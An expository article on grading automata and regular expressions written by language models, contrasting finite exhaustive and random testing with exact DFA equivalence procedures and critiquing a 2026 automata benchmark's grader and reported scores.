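# Grading automata and other formal answers written by language models with finite tests: what exhaustive and random testing can certify

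## What is being graded, and what counts as a correct answer

A formal answer, such as a finite automaton, a regular expression or a database query, is written in a notation with exact rules. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can write such answers, and measuring how often they are right requires marking a great many of them. The usual method is to use a grader, a program that compares the formal object the model produced, called the artifact, with the ground truth, called the reference, and returns a verdict. The reference may be an object of the same kind as the artifact or a specification in some other notation.

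Finite automata are among the simplest formal objects that raise the full problem of grading. Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, asked three language models to construct automata and published their grading code. One task, a textbook exercise small enough to follow by hand, is to build an automaton that accepts exactly those strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is a.

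### Strings, languages and automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, here {a, b}. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, and the empty string, written ε, has no symbols. A language, in the technical sense, is a set of strings. The language of the exercise contains abb, aaa and bbaba. It excludes baa, whose third-to-last letter is b, and all strings with fewer than three letters, which have no third-to-last letter. For every n ≥ 3, exactly half of the 2ⁿ strings of length n belong to the language, so it is infinite.

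An infinite set needs a finite description, and a regular expression is one. *Language Generation* (2025) gives the standard definition, which builds large expressions out of small ones. A single letter defines the language that contains only that letter, ε defines the language that contains only the empty string, and ∅ defines the language with no strings in it. If r and s are expressions, then (r+s) defines the strings that belong to either language, (rs) defines the strings made of one from r followed by one from s, and r* defines the strings made of zero or more pieces from r. The exercise then comes out as

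(a+b)\*a(a+b)(a+b)

which reads: any string whatever, then an a, then two more letters of either kind. Programmers usually write | where this notation has +, and in their notation + means "one or more", so the same characters can define different languages depending on who reads them.

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has five parts: a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each pair of a state and a letter. The DFA starts in q₀ and reads a string from left to right, moving at each letter to the state that δ gives. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. The language it describes is the set of strings it accepts. DFAs and regular expressions describe exactly the same languages, the regular languages, so an examiner can set a question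 in one notation and ask for the answer in the other.

The exercise is difficult because a DFA cannot detect that the string is about to end. Lecture slides from the University of Washington show that five states would be enough if the condition concerned the third letter from the start. Three states count up to the letter, one accepts and one rejects. When counting from the end, any letter may turn out to be third from last, so the state must always record the latest three letters. Each letter has two possible values, so this takes eight states.

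| State (last three letters) | Next state on a | Next state on b | Accepting? | Name in GPT-5.1's answer | Name in Gemini-2.5-Flash's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bbb (start) | bba | bbb | no | q0 | q0 |
| bba | baa | bab | no | q1 | q1 |
| bab | aba | abb | no | q2 | q3 |
| baa | aaa | aab | no | q3 | q2 |
| abb | bba | bbb | yes | q4 | q7 |
| aba | baa | bab | yes | q5 | q6 |
| aab | aba | abb | yes | q6 | q5 |
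| aaa | aaa | aab | yes | q7 | q4 |

The state bbb can double as the start state because neither a missing letter nor a b in the third-to-last position gets a string accepted. On the string baab, the machine stays in bbb after the first letter, then moves to bba, baa and finally aab, which is an accepting state. This is correct, since the third-to-last letter of baab is a.

Eight states are also the minimum, as the University at Buffalo course notes *Finite Automata and Languages* (2026) point out. Suppose a smaller machine reached the same state after a string ending in aab and a string ending in abb. If one more b is added to each, the first string ends in abb, which the machine should accept, and the second ends in bbb, which it should reject. The machine would treat the two alike, so it would be wrong on one of them. A similar argument separates every other pair of states in the table.

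### Why comparing text or diagrams fails

All three models in the study by Shelat and colleagues solved this exercise. GPT-5.1 and Grok-4.1-fast-reasoning returned the same transition table. Gemini-2.5-Flash numbered the states in another order, as the last two columns above show, so 14 of its 16 transitions are written differently from those of the other two models. A grader that compared the files character by character, with GPT-5.1's answer as the reference, would mark Gemini's correct machine wrong. Even if everyone agrees to call the start state q0, there are 5,040 ways to assign the other seven names. Stanford University's *Solutions for Practice with Automata* (2020) has another version, in which the state for aab is named {q₀, q₂, q₃}, because the course derives the DFA mechanically from a smaller machine and labels each state with a set of that machine's states.

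If equivalent machines differed only in the names of their states, a program could correct for that, for instance by renumbering the states of both machines in the order in which a fixed walk from the start reaches them. But equivalent machines can also differ in size. The University at Buffalo notes give a three-state DFA for the binary strings that end in 1, with a separate start state for "nothing read yet". They then merge the start state with the state for "last letter was 0", since both reject and both have the same transitions, which leaves a two-state DFA for the same language. Conversely, splitting a state in two gives the third-to-last-letter machine a ninth state. One can also add any number of states that no string reaches, so each regular language has infinitely many DFAs, and their diagrams can look quite different.

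Whether surplus states count against an answer depends on what the question required. Shelat and colleagues list redundant and unreachable states among the models' recurring faults and write that such states "further invalidate the answer". But their stated marking criterion is a correct DFA, which need not be minimal. By that criterion, an answer with surplus states is still correct if the machine accepts exactly the right strings.

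Regular expressions have the same problem. *Neural Generation of Regular Expressions from Natural Language with Minimal Domain Knowledge* (2016) gives the example of (a|b) and (b|a), which differ as text but match the same strings, and therefore scores answers by what the expressions match. *InfeRE* (2023) presents a system that translates English descriptions into regular expressions. On a test set of 2,500 descriptions, the same outputs score 53.4% by exact text comparison and 69.2% when each output and its reference answer are converted to DFAs and compared.

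The figures in *InfeRE* suggest that text comparison does not lower every system's score by the same amount. The full system samples many candidate expressions, groups those with the same meaning and picks from the largest group. A version without this voting step scores higher on text, 55.5% against 53.4%, but lower on meaning, 67.8% against 69.2%. The margins are small, but the two measures rank the versions in opposite orders.

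### Equivalence, and the two ways a verdict can be wrong

A grader should therefore check equivalence. An artifact A and a reference R are equivalent if they give the same result on every possible input. For automata, this means that A and R accept exactly the same strings, so they have the same language. For database queries, the inputs are databases, and the two queries must return the same result on every database.

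The definition quantifies over infinitely many inputs, but a test can run only finitely many. Nearly all the problems with test-based graders arise from this.

A counterexample is an input on which the artifact and the reference give different results. Shelat and colleagues give one for a harder variant of the exercise, in which the fourth-to-last letter must be a and the substring bb may not appear before any a. Gemini-2.5-Flash returned a sixteen-state machine that correctly accepts aaaa and aaab but also accepts aaa, which has no fourth-to-last letter. That one string is enough to show that the machine is wrong, however many other strings it classifies correctly.

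Agreement with the reference language on a finite list of test strings does not prove that a DFA is correct. For any such list, we can choose a string longer than all the others and change the reference language by adding that string if it was absent or removing it if it was present. The changed language is still regular, because adding or removing finitely many strings keeps a regular language regular. So some DFA accepts it, and that DFA is wrong but passes every test on the list. To rule out a wrong answer, we need some further fact about the DFA being graded, such as a limit on its number of states. This argument does not show how likely a wrong answer is to pass, and a DFA constructed to pass the list may look nothing like the mistakes that models actually make.

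A grader can pass a wrong artifact, which is a false pass, or fail a right one, which is a false fail. If the reference is sound, text comparison can make only false fails, because two identical texts in the same notation define the same language. If both the reference and the code are sound, a finite test can make only false passes, because a right answer has no counterexamples to find.

*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) illustrates both errors with an experiment on queries for Joern, a tool that turns source code into a searchable graph. The model Qwen 2.5 72B wrote queries for 20 tasks, three times each. Its query matched the reference query letter for letter in 26.7% of the 60 trials and returned the same results as the reference in 43.3%. Narasimhan concludes that text comparison understates correctness, and the gap of ten trials does look like false fails. But each comparison of results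 used the graph of a single software project. Two queries that return the same results on one project can return different results on another, so the 43.3% may include some false passes.

Grading this way treats the reference as the standard, even on points that the question leaves open. For example, "the third-to-last letter is a" does not strictly specify whether to accept the string ab, which has only two letters. The reference regular expression rejects ab because it matches only strings of at least three letters. A model that read the sentence differently would fail. Comparing its artifact with the reference cannot show whether it deserved to fail, because that depends on the wording of the task.

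### Other ways to grade, and why builders choose tests

Human graders can notice things that a test cannot detect, such as the misreading behind a wrong transition, but they are slow and do not always agree. In *LLM-Based Automated State Machine Generation and Assessment* (Abdelrahman Ibrahim, Miller and colleagues, 2026), two people independently marked machine-written state diagrams for devices such as a printer and a bread maker, giving each element 0, 0.5 or 1. Their agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), exceeded 0.80 on only 43.5% of the problems they evaluated, and they had to reconcile their marks by discussion. These diagrams carry guards, actions and nested states, and several designs may be acceptable, so raters would probably disagree less on plain DFAs, where a right answer is a matter of fact.

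Another language model can also grade the answers. In the same study, three models marked the diagrams against a reference solution, and their agreement with the reconciled human marks was 0.59 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.66 for GPT-5.5 and 0.69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Abdelrahman Ibrahim and colleagues describe the bias as conservative because the models often gave no credit where people gave half, as Claude did in 72.2% of such cases. This tendency towards false fails is less clear for GPT-5.5, which agreed with only 66.4% of the human zeros and mostly gave half credit to the rest. A model's grade is also an opinion that someone else would have to check, whereas anyone can run a counterexample through both machines.

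For DFAs and regular expressions there is also an exact decision procedure, an algorithm that always ends with a correct yes or no. Tests are still attractive because they need only a way to run the artifact and the reference on an input, and most programming languages include a regular-expression engine that can serve as the reference. A failed test also produces a specific string that a person can check, or that an experimenter can give back to the model as a hint, as Shelat and colleagues did.

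Sometimes testing is the only method available. *Lost in Translation?* (2025) evaluates translations of regular expressions into the Dynatrace Pattern Language, a notation for parsing log files. No algorithm produces a DFA from this notation, so the graders generated random strings, some that the original expression matches and some that it does not, and checked that the translation matched the first group and rejected the second. The paper compares this to unit tests, the small checks that programmers write for their own code, and calls the result strong empirical evidence that falls short of a formal proof. Shelat and colleagues did not face this constraint, because their references were ordinary regular expressions. They still used tests, had at least two people inspect every DFA, and made "likely correct" the most favourable verdict their program could give.

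## A published grader, step by step

Shelat and colleagues released their study in January 2026 and published it that July in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. To find out whether language models construct automata by reasoning or by recalling solutions from their training data, they compared scores on familiar problems with scores on problems they had made up. This comparison is reliable only if the grader scored the answers accurately.

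### The problems and their references

The benchmark has 320 items. Fifty are questions about definitions and basic facts of automata theory. All three models answered every one correctly, so ignorance of the terms cannot explain their later errors. Another 90, including the third-to-last-letter exercise, are construction problems from textbooks and university problem sets, each with a solution on the public internet. The remaining 180 are new construction problems.

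The team wrote 60 of the new problems by hand, combining conditions that rarely occur together in courses. One asks for the binary strings whose final bit equals the XOR of the first three bits. Another encodes the Ruy Lopez chess opening as a string of moves. They searched for each problem in the top 100 Google results, standard textbooks and popular repositories, and found none of them.

The other 120 problems start from random nondeterministic finite automata (NFAs) with five to eight states. An NFA may have several possible next states, or none, for the same state and letter, and it accepts a string if at least one path for that string ends in an accepting state. To turn an NFA into an exam question, the authors wrote an equation for each state describing the strings that lead to it. They solved the equations with Arden's theorem: if R = Q + RP and P does not contain the empty string,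 then R = QP\*.

In the paper's worked example, a string leads to the start state q₀ if it is empty, or if it consists of a string that leads to q₀ followed by b. So q₀ = ε + q₀b, and the theorem gives q₀ = b\*. The equation for the next state becomes q₁ = q₀a + q₁(a+ba) after one substitution, which gives q₁ = b\*a(a+ba)\*. Continuing to the two accepting states and joining their expressions produces the language

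b\*a(a+ba)\*bb(a+b)\* + b\*bb\*a(a+b)\*

The model receives only the expression. This one is simpler than it looks. It describes the strings that either begin with b and contain an a or begin with a and contain bb, and five states are enough to recognize them.

The authors converted the NFA to the reference DFA by the subset construction, in which each DFA state stands for a set of NFA states. Eight NFA states have 2⁸ = 256 subsets, so no reference DFA in this group needs more than 256 states. The paper classes 51 of the 120 generated problems as hard and describes hard problems as those whose smallest DFA has at least 13 states. Code in an appendix uses a different rule, which scores each expression by its nesting, operators and length and then divides the list into thirds. That code would label at least 40 of the 120 problems easy, but the paper reports 26, so it cannot have produced the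 published split.

The problem sets grew out of two university courses with 300 students in all, where five teaching assistants and two faculty members checked the material. Shelat and colleagues then validated the references by formal reasoning and automated behavioural testing, the same kind of finite test they used on the models.

### From the prompt to a file

The models had to answer in JSON, a text format for structured data, with exactly five entries: the states, the alphabet, the start state, the accepting states and the transitions. The prompt also required the DFA to be total, with no transition left out. Each answer could be at most 4,000 tokens long, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The authors set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next token instead of drawing one at random.

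A script queried the model up to three times until it got readable JSON. If all three attempts failed, the script stored a short error record in place of the DFA. The script also stored the reference regular expression, and the grader later compares the artifact with this stored expression, even though each generated problem has a reference DFA.

### What the program checks

The grader is a Python script of a few hundred lines, which the authors print in full. It handles one artifact at a time and checks the format first. It loads the file and checks that all five entries are present, that four of them have the right type, and that the start state appears in the list of states. An artifact that fails here gets a verdict without being run on any strings. If a model produced no readable answer, its error record also fails here because it lacks the five entries.

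The program next checks totality, confirming that every state has a transition on every letter and that each transition leads to a state on the list. Some textbooks allow a DFA to omit transitions and treat a missing one as a rejection. The prompt ruled that out, so a machine with a missing transition fails even if it would classify every string correctly under that convention. The program still runs such a machine on the test strings, counting a missing transition as a rejection, and reports the gap at the end.

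The program then fetches the reference expression and compiles it with Python's regular-expression engine. It now has two procedures that take a string and return yes or no. One follows the artifact's transitions, and the other uses the engine to check whether the whole string matches the reference.

The test strings come from two sources. The exhaustive test covers every string of zero to six letters, which for a two-letter alphabet makes

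1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 strings.

With three letters, the same bound gives 1,093 strings. The program adds 2,000 different random strings of up to 15 letters and drops those that the exhaustive test already contains. (The paper's main text gives the random lengths as 7 to 15, but the code also draws shorter ones.) The program therefore tests an artifact over two letters on at most 2,127 strings.

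Whenever the two procedures disagree, the program saves the string and both results. It stops testing after 100 counterexamples, so it may test a badly wrong machine on only a few hundred strings, but it tests a machine with no counterexamples on the whole list. The program then writes a report with one of seven verdicts.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| invalid_json | The program cannot load the file |
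| schema_invalid | An entry is missing or has the wrong type, or the start state is not on the list of states |
| no_ground_truth_regex | The program finds no reference expression |
| regex_compile_error | Python cannot compile the reference expression |
| not_total | A transition is missing or leads to a state that is not on the list |
| incorrect | The machine is total, but there is at least one counterexample |
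| likely_correct | The machine is total, and there are no counterexamples |

Two of these verdicts, no_ground_truth_regex and regex_compile_error, mean that there is a problem with the reference and the program does not grade the artifact. If a machine has both a gap and a counterexample, the program reports the gap.

### Three wrong answers to one problem

The paper prints all three models' answers to the problem mentioned earlier, in which the fourth-to-last letter must be a and bb may not come before any a. The team posed it in words, so the grader needs an expression for it. One that works is

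(a|ba)\*(a|ba)(aaa|aab|aba|abb|baa|bab|bbb)

in Python's notation. The first two groups produce every string that ends in a and does not contain bb. That final a becomes the fourth-to-last letter of the whole string. The last group lists the permitted endings, which are all the three-letter strings except bba.

GPT-5.1 returned a machine with 33 states, eight of them accepting (q24 to q31). It satisfies the format and has all 66 transitions, so it reaches the string tests. The string aaaa belongs to the language, since its fourth-to-last letter is a and it contains no b at all. On this string the machine moves as follows:

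q0 → q1 → q3 → q5 → q8

The state q8 is not accepting, so the machine rejects a string it should accept.

The machine also gets many other strings wrong. From q0, no route reaches an accepting state in fewer than seven steps, so the machine rejects all 127 strings in the exhaustive test. The language contains 42 of them (7 of length four, 14 of length five and 21 of length six). The other 85 rejections are correct, so a grader that awarded marks for the share of strings classified correctly would give the machine 67%.

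On longer strings the machine tends to make the opposite mistake, accepting strings it should reject. It accepts abbbbbb, whose fourth-to-last letter is b. Once it enters q30 or q31, it can only move between those two accepting states, so it accepts every continuation, including those that put an a after bb. The exhaustive test has already found 42 counterexamples, and the random strings would almost certainly bring the total to the limit of 100.

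The other two models also fail early. The program generates strings from shortest to longest, and alphabetically within each length, so one can work out by hand where it would find the first counterexample.

| Model | States in its answer | First counterexample | Place in the test order | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 16 | aaa | 8th | accepts a string with no fourth-to-last letter |
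| GPT-5.1 | 33 | aaaa | 16th | rejects a string in the language |
| Grok-4.1-fast-reasoning | 29 | abba | 22nd | accepts a string with bb before an a |

Grok's machine comes closest. It is right on all 15 strings of up to three letters and on 15 of the 16 strings of length four. The one error at length four occurs because the machine applies the ban on bb at the start of a string, where bb leads to a state from which nothing is accepted, but not after an initial a.

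### Human inspection

An answer counted as correct only if the program returned likely_correct and the answer also passed human inspection. The reviewers came from Shelat and colleagues' research team, worked independently and did not know which model had produced a DFA. They checked whether the model had interpreted the language correctly, whether each state had a sensible meaning and whether the transitions followed from those meanings.

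Requiring both can only reduce the number of false passes. A reviewer may notice that a machine forgets a condition after a long prefix that no test string contains. But requiring both can also add false fails, which a sound test alone cannot produce. Criteria such as sensible state meanings concern how a machine works, so a DFA that accepts exactly the right language can fail because no reader finds its states natural.

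It is hard to tell how much the inspection contributed. At the stated sizes, three models answering 90 familiar problems under one prompt and 180 new problems under three prompts would produce 1,890 answers, or 3,780 readings for two reviewers. That excludes a fourth style of prompt, which asks for four DFAs per problem. Many of these machines have a dozen states or more. The paper's ethics statement describes the human inspection as "targeted", which fits poorly with the claim that reviewers examined everything. The paper also gives no figure for agreement between reviewers, and no count of DFAs that passed the program and then failed inspection, which would be direct evidence of how often the finite test let a wrong answer through.

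### The scores, and what newer models do

The success rates are as follows.

| Problems and prompt | GPT-5.1 | Grok-4.1-fast-reasoning | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, direct | 84.2% | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| New, direct | 20.67% | 59.12% | 29.33% |
| New, told to think step by step | 16.67% | 51.90% | 23.33% |
| New, step by step with a worked example | 19.33% | 55.87% | 28.10% |
| New, four construction methods | 24.10% | timed out | 54.00% |

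On direct prompts, the drop from familiar to new problems is between 30 and 64 percentage points. The authors attribute it to memorisation, saying that the models retrieve known constructions but cannot compose new ones. A handful of grading errors could not explain such a large drop. However, many of the new problems also have longer expressions and need larger machines than a typical textbook exercise, so the comparison does not separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty.

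The percentages also do not fit the stated problem counts. No whole number of problems out of 90 gives 84.2%, 89.5% or 85.0%, and no whole number out of 180 gives any of the three direct scores on new problems. GPT-5.1's 20.67% and Gemini's 29.33% would be 31 and 44 out of 150. Either the scores come from different problem sets than those described, or they are averages of some kind.

These results are for models from late 2025, and according to the paper's table of settings, none ran with a special reasoning mode. The only model with "reasoning" in its name did far better than the other two on direct prompts, and later work suggests that enabling a reasoning mode matters a great deal.

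In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) gave models strings labelled as inside or outside a hidden language and asked for a regular expression. Their grader checks exact equivalence, so passing it proves the expression correct. The hidden languages needed three to nine DFA states and were grouped by how deeply their expressions nest the star operator. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 38.1% of the problems with one level of stars and 14.3% of those with two. At its highest setting, it solved 90.5% and 71.4%. When the grader also returned counterexamples and the model could revise its answer, the figures at the highest setting rose to 100% and 95.2%. Each group had only 21 expressions, each run once, but the differences between the settings are very large.

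Performance on a harder construction task also depended on the amount of reasoning. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) asked models to write digital circuits, which are finite-state machines with outputs, from specifications in temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. If no circuit could satisfy the specification, the model had to supply a strategy that proved this. A model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a finite-state system, checked each answer. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of 1,586 problems (88%) at the first attempt at its highest reasoning setting, but only 123 (8%) with no reasoning tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 1,193, and the best conventional tool in the 2025 competition for such tools solved 1,297.

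A smaller model could already translate descriptions of simple languages into formal notation fairly reliably. In *NILE*, Kneisel, Schmellenkamp and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to turn students' descriptions of six regular languages into regular expressions. The expression matched a plausible reading of the description in 95.78% of cases for the three languages used to develop the prompts, and in 82.74% for the three held-out languages.

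None of these studies used the 180 new problems, so they do not update the benchmark score. But they make it risky to read 20.67% as a measure of what language models can do with automata, because much of GPT-5.1's failure may come from answering with little or no reasoning.

### The "finite validation horizon"

Shelat and colleagues write that exhaustive testing up to a bound, with random testing beyond it, gives "strong empirical assurance" but does not formally prove equivalence for all strings. The test may miss rare counterexamples beyond the tested lengths, which could make the reported accuracy too high. In the appendix with the code, they repeat the point and ask readers to take a passing DFA as likely correct "within the tested bounds". They also call equivalence undecidable by finite testing alone, although an exact procedure exists for DFAs and regular expressions, and warn that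 Python's engine may depart from the textbook meaning of an expression in unusual cases. They regard the human inspection as a partial remedy.

The authors are less careful in the introduction, where they list as an advantage of DFAs that correctness is "formally verifiable through exhaustive testing". That would be true if the tests covered long enough strings for the machines in question, but the authors do not argue that six letters are enough, and some of their reference DFAs have 13 or more states.

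The acknowledged error is harmless to the paper's main finding. Any counterexamples the tests missed would mean that the models solved even fewer problems than reported. If such misses are more common among large machines, they would inflate the scores on new problems more than those on familiar ones, and the true drop would be wider than the published one. The limitation matters much more to someone who wants to rely on a particular DFA with the verdict likely_correct, because a single missed counterexample would make that DFA wrong.

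## Exact equivalence: when the question can be settled outright

A grader that has both the artifact and the reference as DFAs can avoid this risk. A short, fast procedure decides whether two DFAs are equivalent, either by finding a counterexample or by proving that there is none.

### Searching pairs of states

The procedure works with pairs of states instead of strings. Suppose both machines read the same string, and the artifact ends in state p while the reference ends in state q. If exactly one of p and q is accepting, the string is a counterexample. If another string leads to the same pair (p, q), adding the same symbols to both strings will always lead to the same pair again, so we need to follow only one of them. Although there are infinitely many strings, machines with m and n states have only m × n pairs.

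1. Put the pair of start states in a queue and mark it as seen.
2. Take the pair at the front of the queue. If one of its states accepts and the other rejects, stop: the machines are not equivalent.
3. For each letter, look up the pair to which that letter leads. If it is new, mark it as seen and add it to the back of the queue.
4. Go back to step 2. If the queue is empty, stop: the machines are equivalent.

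This is called the product construction because the pairs are the states of a larger "product" machine that runs both DFAs at once. The queue makes the search breadth first, so it reaches each pair by a shortest string. If the program also stores the letter that led to each pair, it can reconstruct a shortest counterexample when it stops.

*Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (Almeida, Moreira and Reis, 2009) proves that the method is correct. Two DFAs are equivalent exactly when, for every pair of states reached by the same string, both states accept or both reject. The search ends because it adds at most mn pairs to the queue.

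An example in *Automated Grading of Automata with ACL2s* (Kumar, Walter and Manolios, 2023) is small enough to work by hand. The exercise asks for a DFA that accepts the binary strings with an odd number of 1s. The instructor's DFA has two states, even and odd. The student's has four states (e1, e2, o1 and o2), of which o1 and o2 are accepting, but it mistakenly stays in e2 when it reads a 1 there.

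| Pair | Shortest string that reaches it | Student's state | Instructor's state | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε | e1 (rejects) | even (rejects) | yes |
| 2 | 1 | o1 (accepts) | odd (accepts) | yes |
| 3 | 10 | o2 (accepts) | odd (accepts) | yes |
| 4 | 11 | e2 (rejects) | even (rejects) | yes |
| 5 | 111 | e2 (rejects) | odd (accepts) | no |

The student then redirects the faulty transition to o2. The fifth pair no longer comes up, and the queue is empty after four. Those four pairs prove that the four-state machine and the two-state machine agree on every binary string of any length.

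The same search solves the naming problem from the third-to-last-letter exercise. GPT-5.1's and Gemini's eight-state answers have 64 possible pairs of states, but the search reaches only eight, one for each row of the earlier table. In each of those eight pairs, the states are either both accepting or both rejecting.

### Merging states instead of listing pairs

For large machines, the number of pairs, mn, can be large. In 1971 John Hopcroft and Richard Karp published a method that avoids examining most of them. If the machines are equivalent, every pair the search reaches must consist of two equivalent states. Equivalence is also transitive, so if p is equivalent to q and q to r, then p is equivalent to r. Once the search has reached the first two pairs, it can therefore skip the third.

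The algorithm starts with each of the m + n states in its own group. It merges the groups of the two start states and adds that pair to a queue. For each pair it takes from the queue, it looks up the two successors on each letter. If the successors are already in the same group, it skips them. Otherwise it merges their groups and adds the new pair to the queue. If one state of a pair accepts and the other rejects, the machines differ. *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (2025) describes the same process as building a relation between the states of the two machines and skipping any pair that the relation already implies.

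Each merge reduces the number of groups by one, so there can be at most m + n − 1 merges. For example, suppose one DFA is a cycle of four states, another is a cycle of five, and every state is accepting. The product construction visits all 20 pairs before it establishes that the two are equivalent, while the merging method has all nine states in one group after eight merges.

This saving depends on looking up groups quickly. *Symbolic Algorithms for Language Equivalence and Kleene Algebra with Tests* (2014) explains how to do this with a disjoint-set forest. Each state either represents its group or points to another state in it, so following the pointers leads to the representative, and merging two groups takes one new pointer. Averaged over a long run, each operation takes almost constant time. For an alphabet of k letters, Almeida and colleagues give the total running time as proportional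 to k(m + n), apart from a factor that grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any practical input.

The original algorithm compared accepting and rejecting states only at the end. Almeida and colleagues moved the comparison into the loop, so the program can stop at the first disagreement. For a grader with many wrong answers to mark, stopping early probably matters more than the worst-case running time.

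### How long a counterexample can be

These procedures also show how long the words in an exhaustive test would have to get to prove equivalence. A shortest counterexample never visits the same pair of states twice, so it has at most mn − 1 letters. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011) note in *Remarks on Separating Words* that the best possible bound is much lower, at m + n − 2.

The proof pools all m + n states of the two machines and sorts them into classes. A string separates two states if reading it from one leads to acceptance and reading it from the other leads to rejection. In round k, two states belong to the same class if no string of up to k letters separates them.

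- In round 0 the only available string is ε, so there are at most two classes, the accepting states and the rejecting states. If there is only one class, the machines both accept everything or both reject everything, and they are equivalent.
- Two states stay together in round k + 1 exactly when they were together in round k and each letter takes them to states that were also together in round k. The next sorting therefore depends only on the current one. If a round splits no class, no later round can split one either.
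- Every round until then adds at least one class. The count starts at two and cannot exceed m + n, so at most m + n − 2 rounds can make a split.

If the two start states are still grouped together after round m + n − 2, no later round separates them, and no string is a counterexample. Otherwise, some string of at most m + n − 2 letters is a counterexample. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) proves the corresponding result for two states of a single machine with |Q| states, where the bound is |Q| − 2.

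An exhaustive test up to length m + n − 2 is therefore a proof of equivalence.

For some pairs of machines, this length limit cannot be lowered. Let A be the four-state DFA that rejects exactly the strings whose length leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and let B be the five-state DFA that rejects exactly those whose length leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5. Both are simple cycles that count letters, regardless of which letters they read.

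| Length | State of A | State of B | A | B | Classes after this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | accepts | accepts | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | accepts | accepts | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | accepts | accepts | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | rejects | rejects | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | accepts | accepts | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | accepts | accepts | 7 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | accepts | accepts | 8 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | rejects | accepts | 9 |

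A and B agree on every string of up to six letters and first differ at length 7, which equals the bound of 4 + 5 − 2. Each round of sorting adds only one class, the slowest possible progress, and the two start states separate only when each of the nine states has its own class. The pair search finds the difference at its eighth pair. An exhaustive test up to length 7 covers 255 binary strings. A test that stopped at length 6, like the benchmark's, would cover 127 and miss the difference. For any m, the same pattern with m and m + 1 states gives a first difference at length 2m − 1, again at the bound.

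In *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, Bordais and Neider (2025) use the bound to search for a small DFA that accepts some given strings and as little else as possible. Since the languages are usually infinite, they compare n-state candidates by counting the accepted strings of up to 2n − 2 letters. By the bound, two n-state candidates that accept the same strings up to that length accept the same language.

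The bound holds only if the test looks for errors in both directions. Suppose a grader checks only whether the artifact accepts anything it should reject. This is the same as checking whether the artifact's language overlaps with the set of strings the reference rejects. *Decidability and Shortest Strings in Formal Languages* (2011) shows that for two-letter alphabets and machines of any sizes m and n, the shortest string in such an overlap can have mn − 1 letters. For two machines of 13 states each, the shortest wrongly accepted string could have 168 letters, even though some counterexample, perhaps a wrongly rejected string, has at most 24.

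A shortest counterexample also does not always explain the error most clearly. In *Deciding minimal distinguishing DFAs is NP-complete*, Martens (2023) shows two small DFAs whose shortest counterexample is a string of seven a's. It would be more helpful to say that the first machine accepts every odd-length string of a's and the second does not, and a two-state DFA can describe that set of strings. Programs can find a shortest counterexample in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input size). But Martens proves that finding the smallest DFA that explains a difference in this way is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case.

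### Is equivalence "undecidable via finite testing alone"?

Equivalence between a DFA and a regular expression is decidable, because a program can convert the expression to a DFA and run either of the procedures above. Shelat and colleagues call it undecidable when they explain why a passing answer is only likely correct, but in the usual sense, a problem is undecidable only if no algorithm solves it.

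The phrase "via finite testing alone" suggests a narrower claim, that no finite list of strings can settle the matter. As shown earlier, this is true if someone has to fix the list in advance, with no limit on the number of states. It is false if the grader can choose the list after seeing both machines. It then knows m and n, and the strings of up to m + n − 2 letters are a finite list that no wrong answer can pass. (When the inside of a machine is hidden, a trustworthy upper limit on its number of states can do the same job.)

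Both machines were available for the benchmark's generated problems, but testing every string up to the bound would still have been a poor way to compare them. The bound is 24 letters for an artifact and a reference of 13 states each, the size at which the paper's hard problems begin.

| Method, for two 13-state machines over {a, b} | Most work needed for a proof |
|---|---|
| Merging states | 25 merges |
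| Product construction | 169 pairs |
| Exhaustive test up to length 24 | 33,554,431 strings |

A computer can run 33 million short strings, but the number doubles with each additional state in either machine. In another problem, the fourth-to-last letter must be a and bb may not come before any a. The kind of argument that gave eight states for the third-to-last-letter exercise gives 17 here: 13 for beginnings of strings without bb, and four for beginnings with it. Those four are represented by abb, aabb, abbb and bb, the last of which cannot be extended to an accepted string. GPT-5.1's answer has 33 states, so the length bound is 48, and an exhaustive test would need about 563 trillion strings. The product construction needs at most 561 pairs, and it would stop at aaaa, where the two machines disagree.

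The count of 17 also rules out Gemini's answer to the same problem without any testing, because that DFA has only 16 states and a correct one needs at least 17.

### When the reference is a regular expression

The fast procedures take two DFAs, and a reference often comes as a regular expression. The difficulty is that a short expression can describe a language that needs an enormous DFA. The third-to-last-letter exercise belongs to a family that Almeida and colleagues use to show this:

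(a+b)\*a(a+b)ˡ

The exponent means that the last bracket is repeated l times. In the exercise, l = 2 and the smallest DFA has eight states. In general, the expression contains 2l + 3 letters and its smallest DFA has 2ˡ⁺¹ states, because its state must record the last l + 1 letters read. With l = 20, the expression has 43 letters and the smallest DFA has 2,097,152 states.

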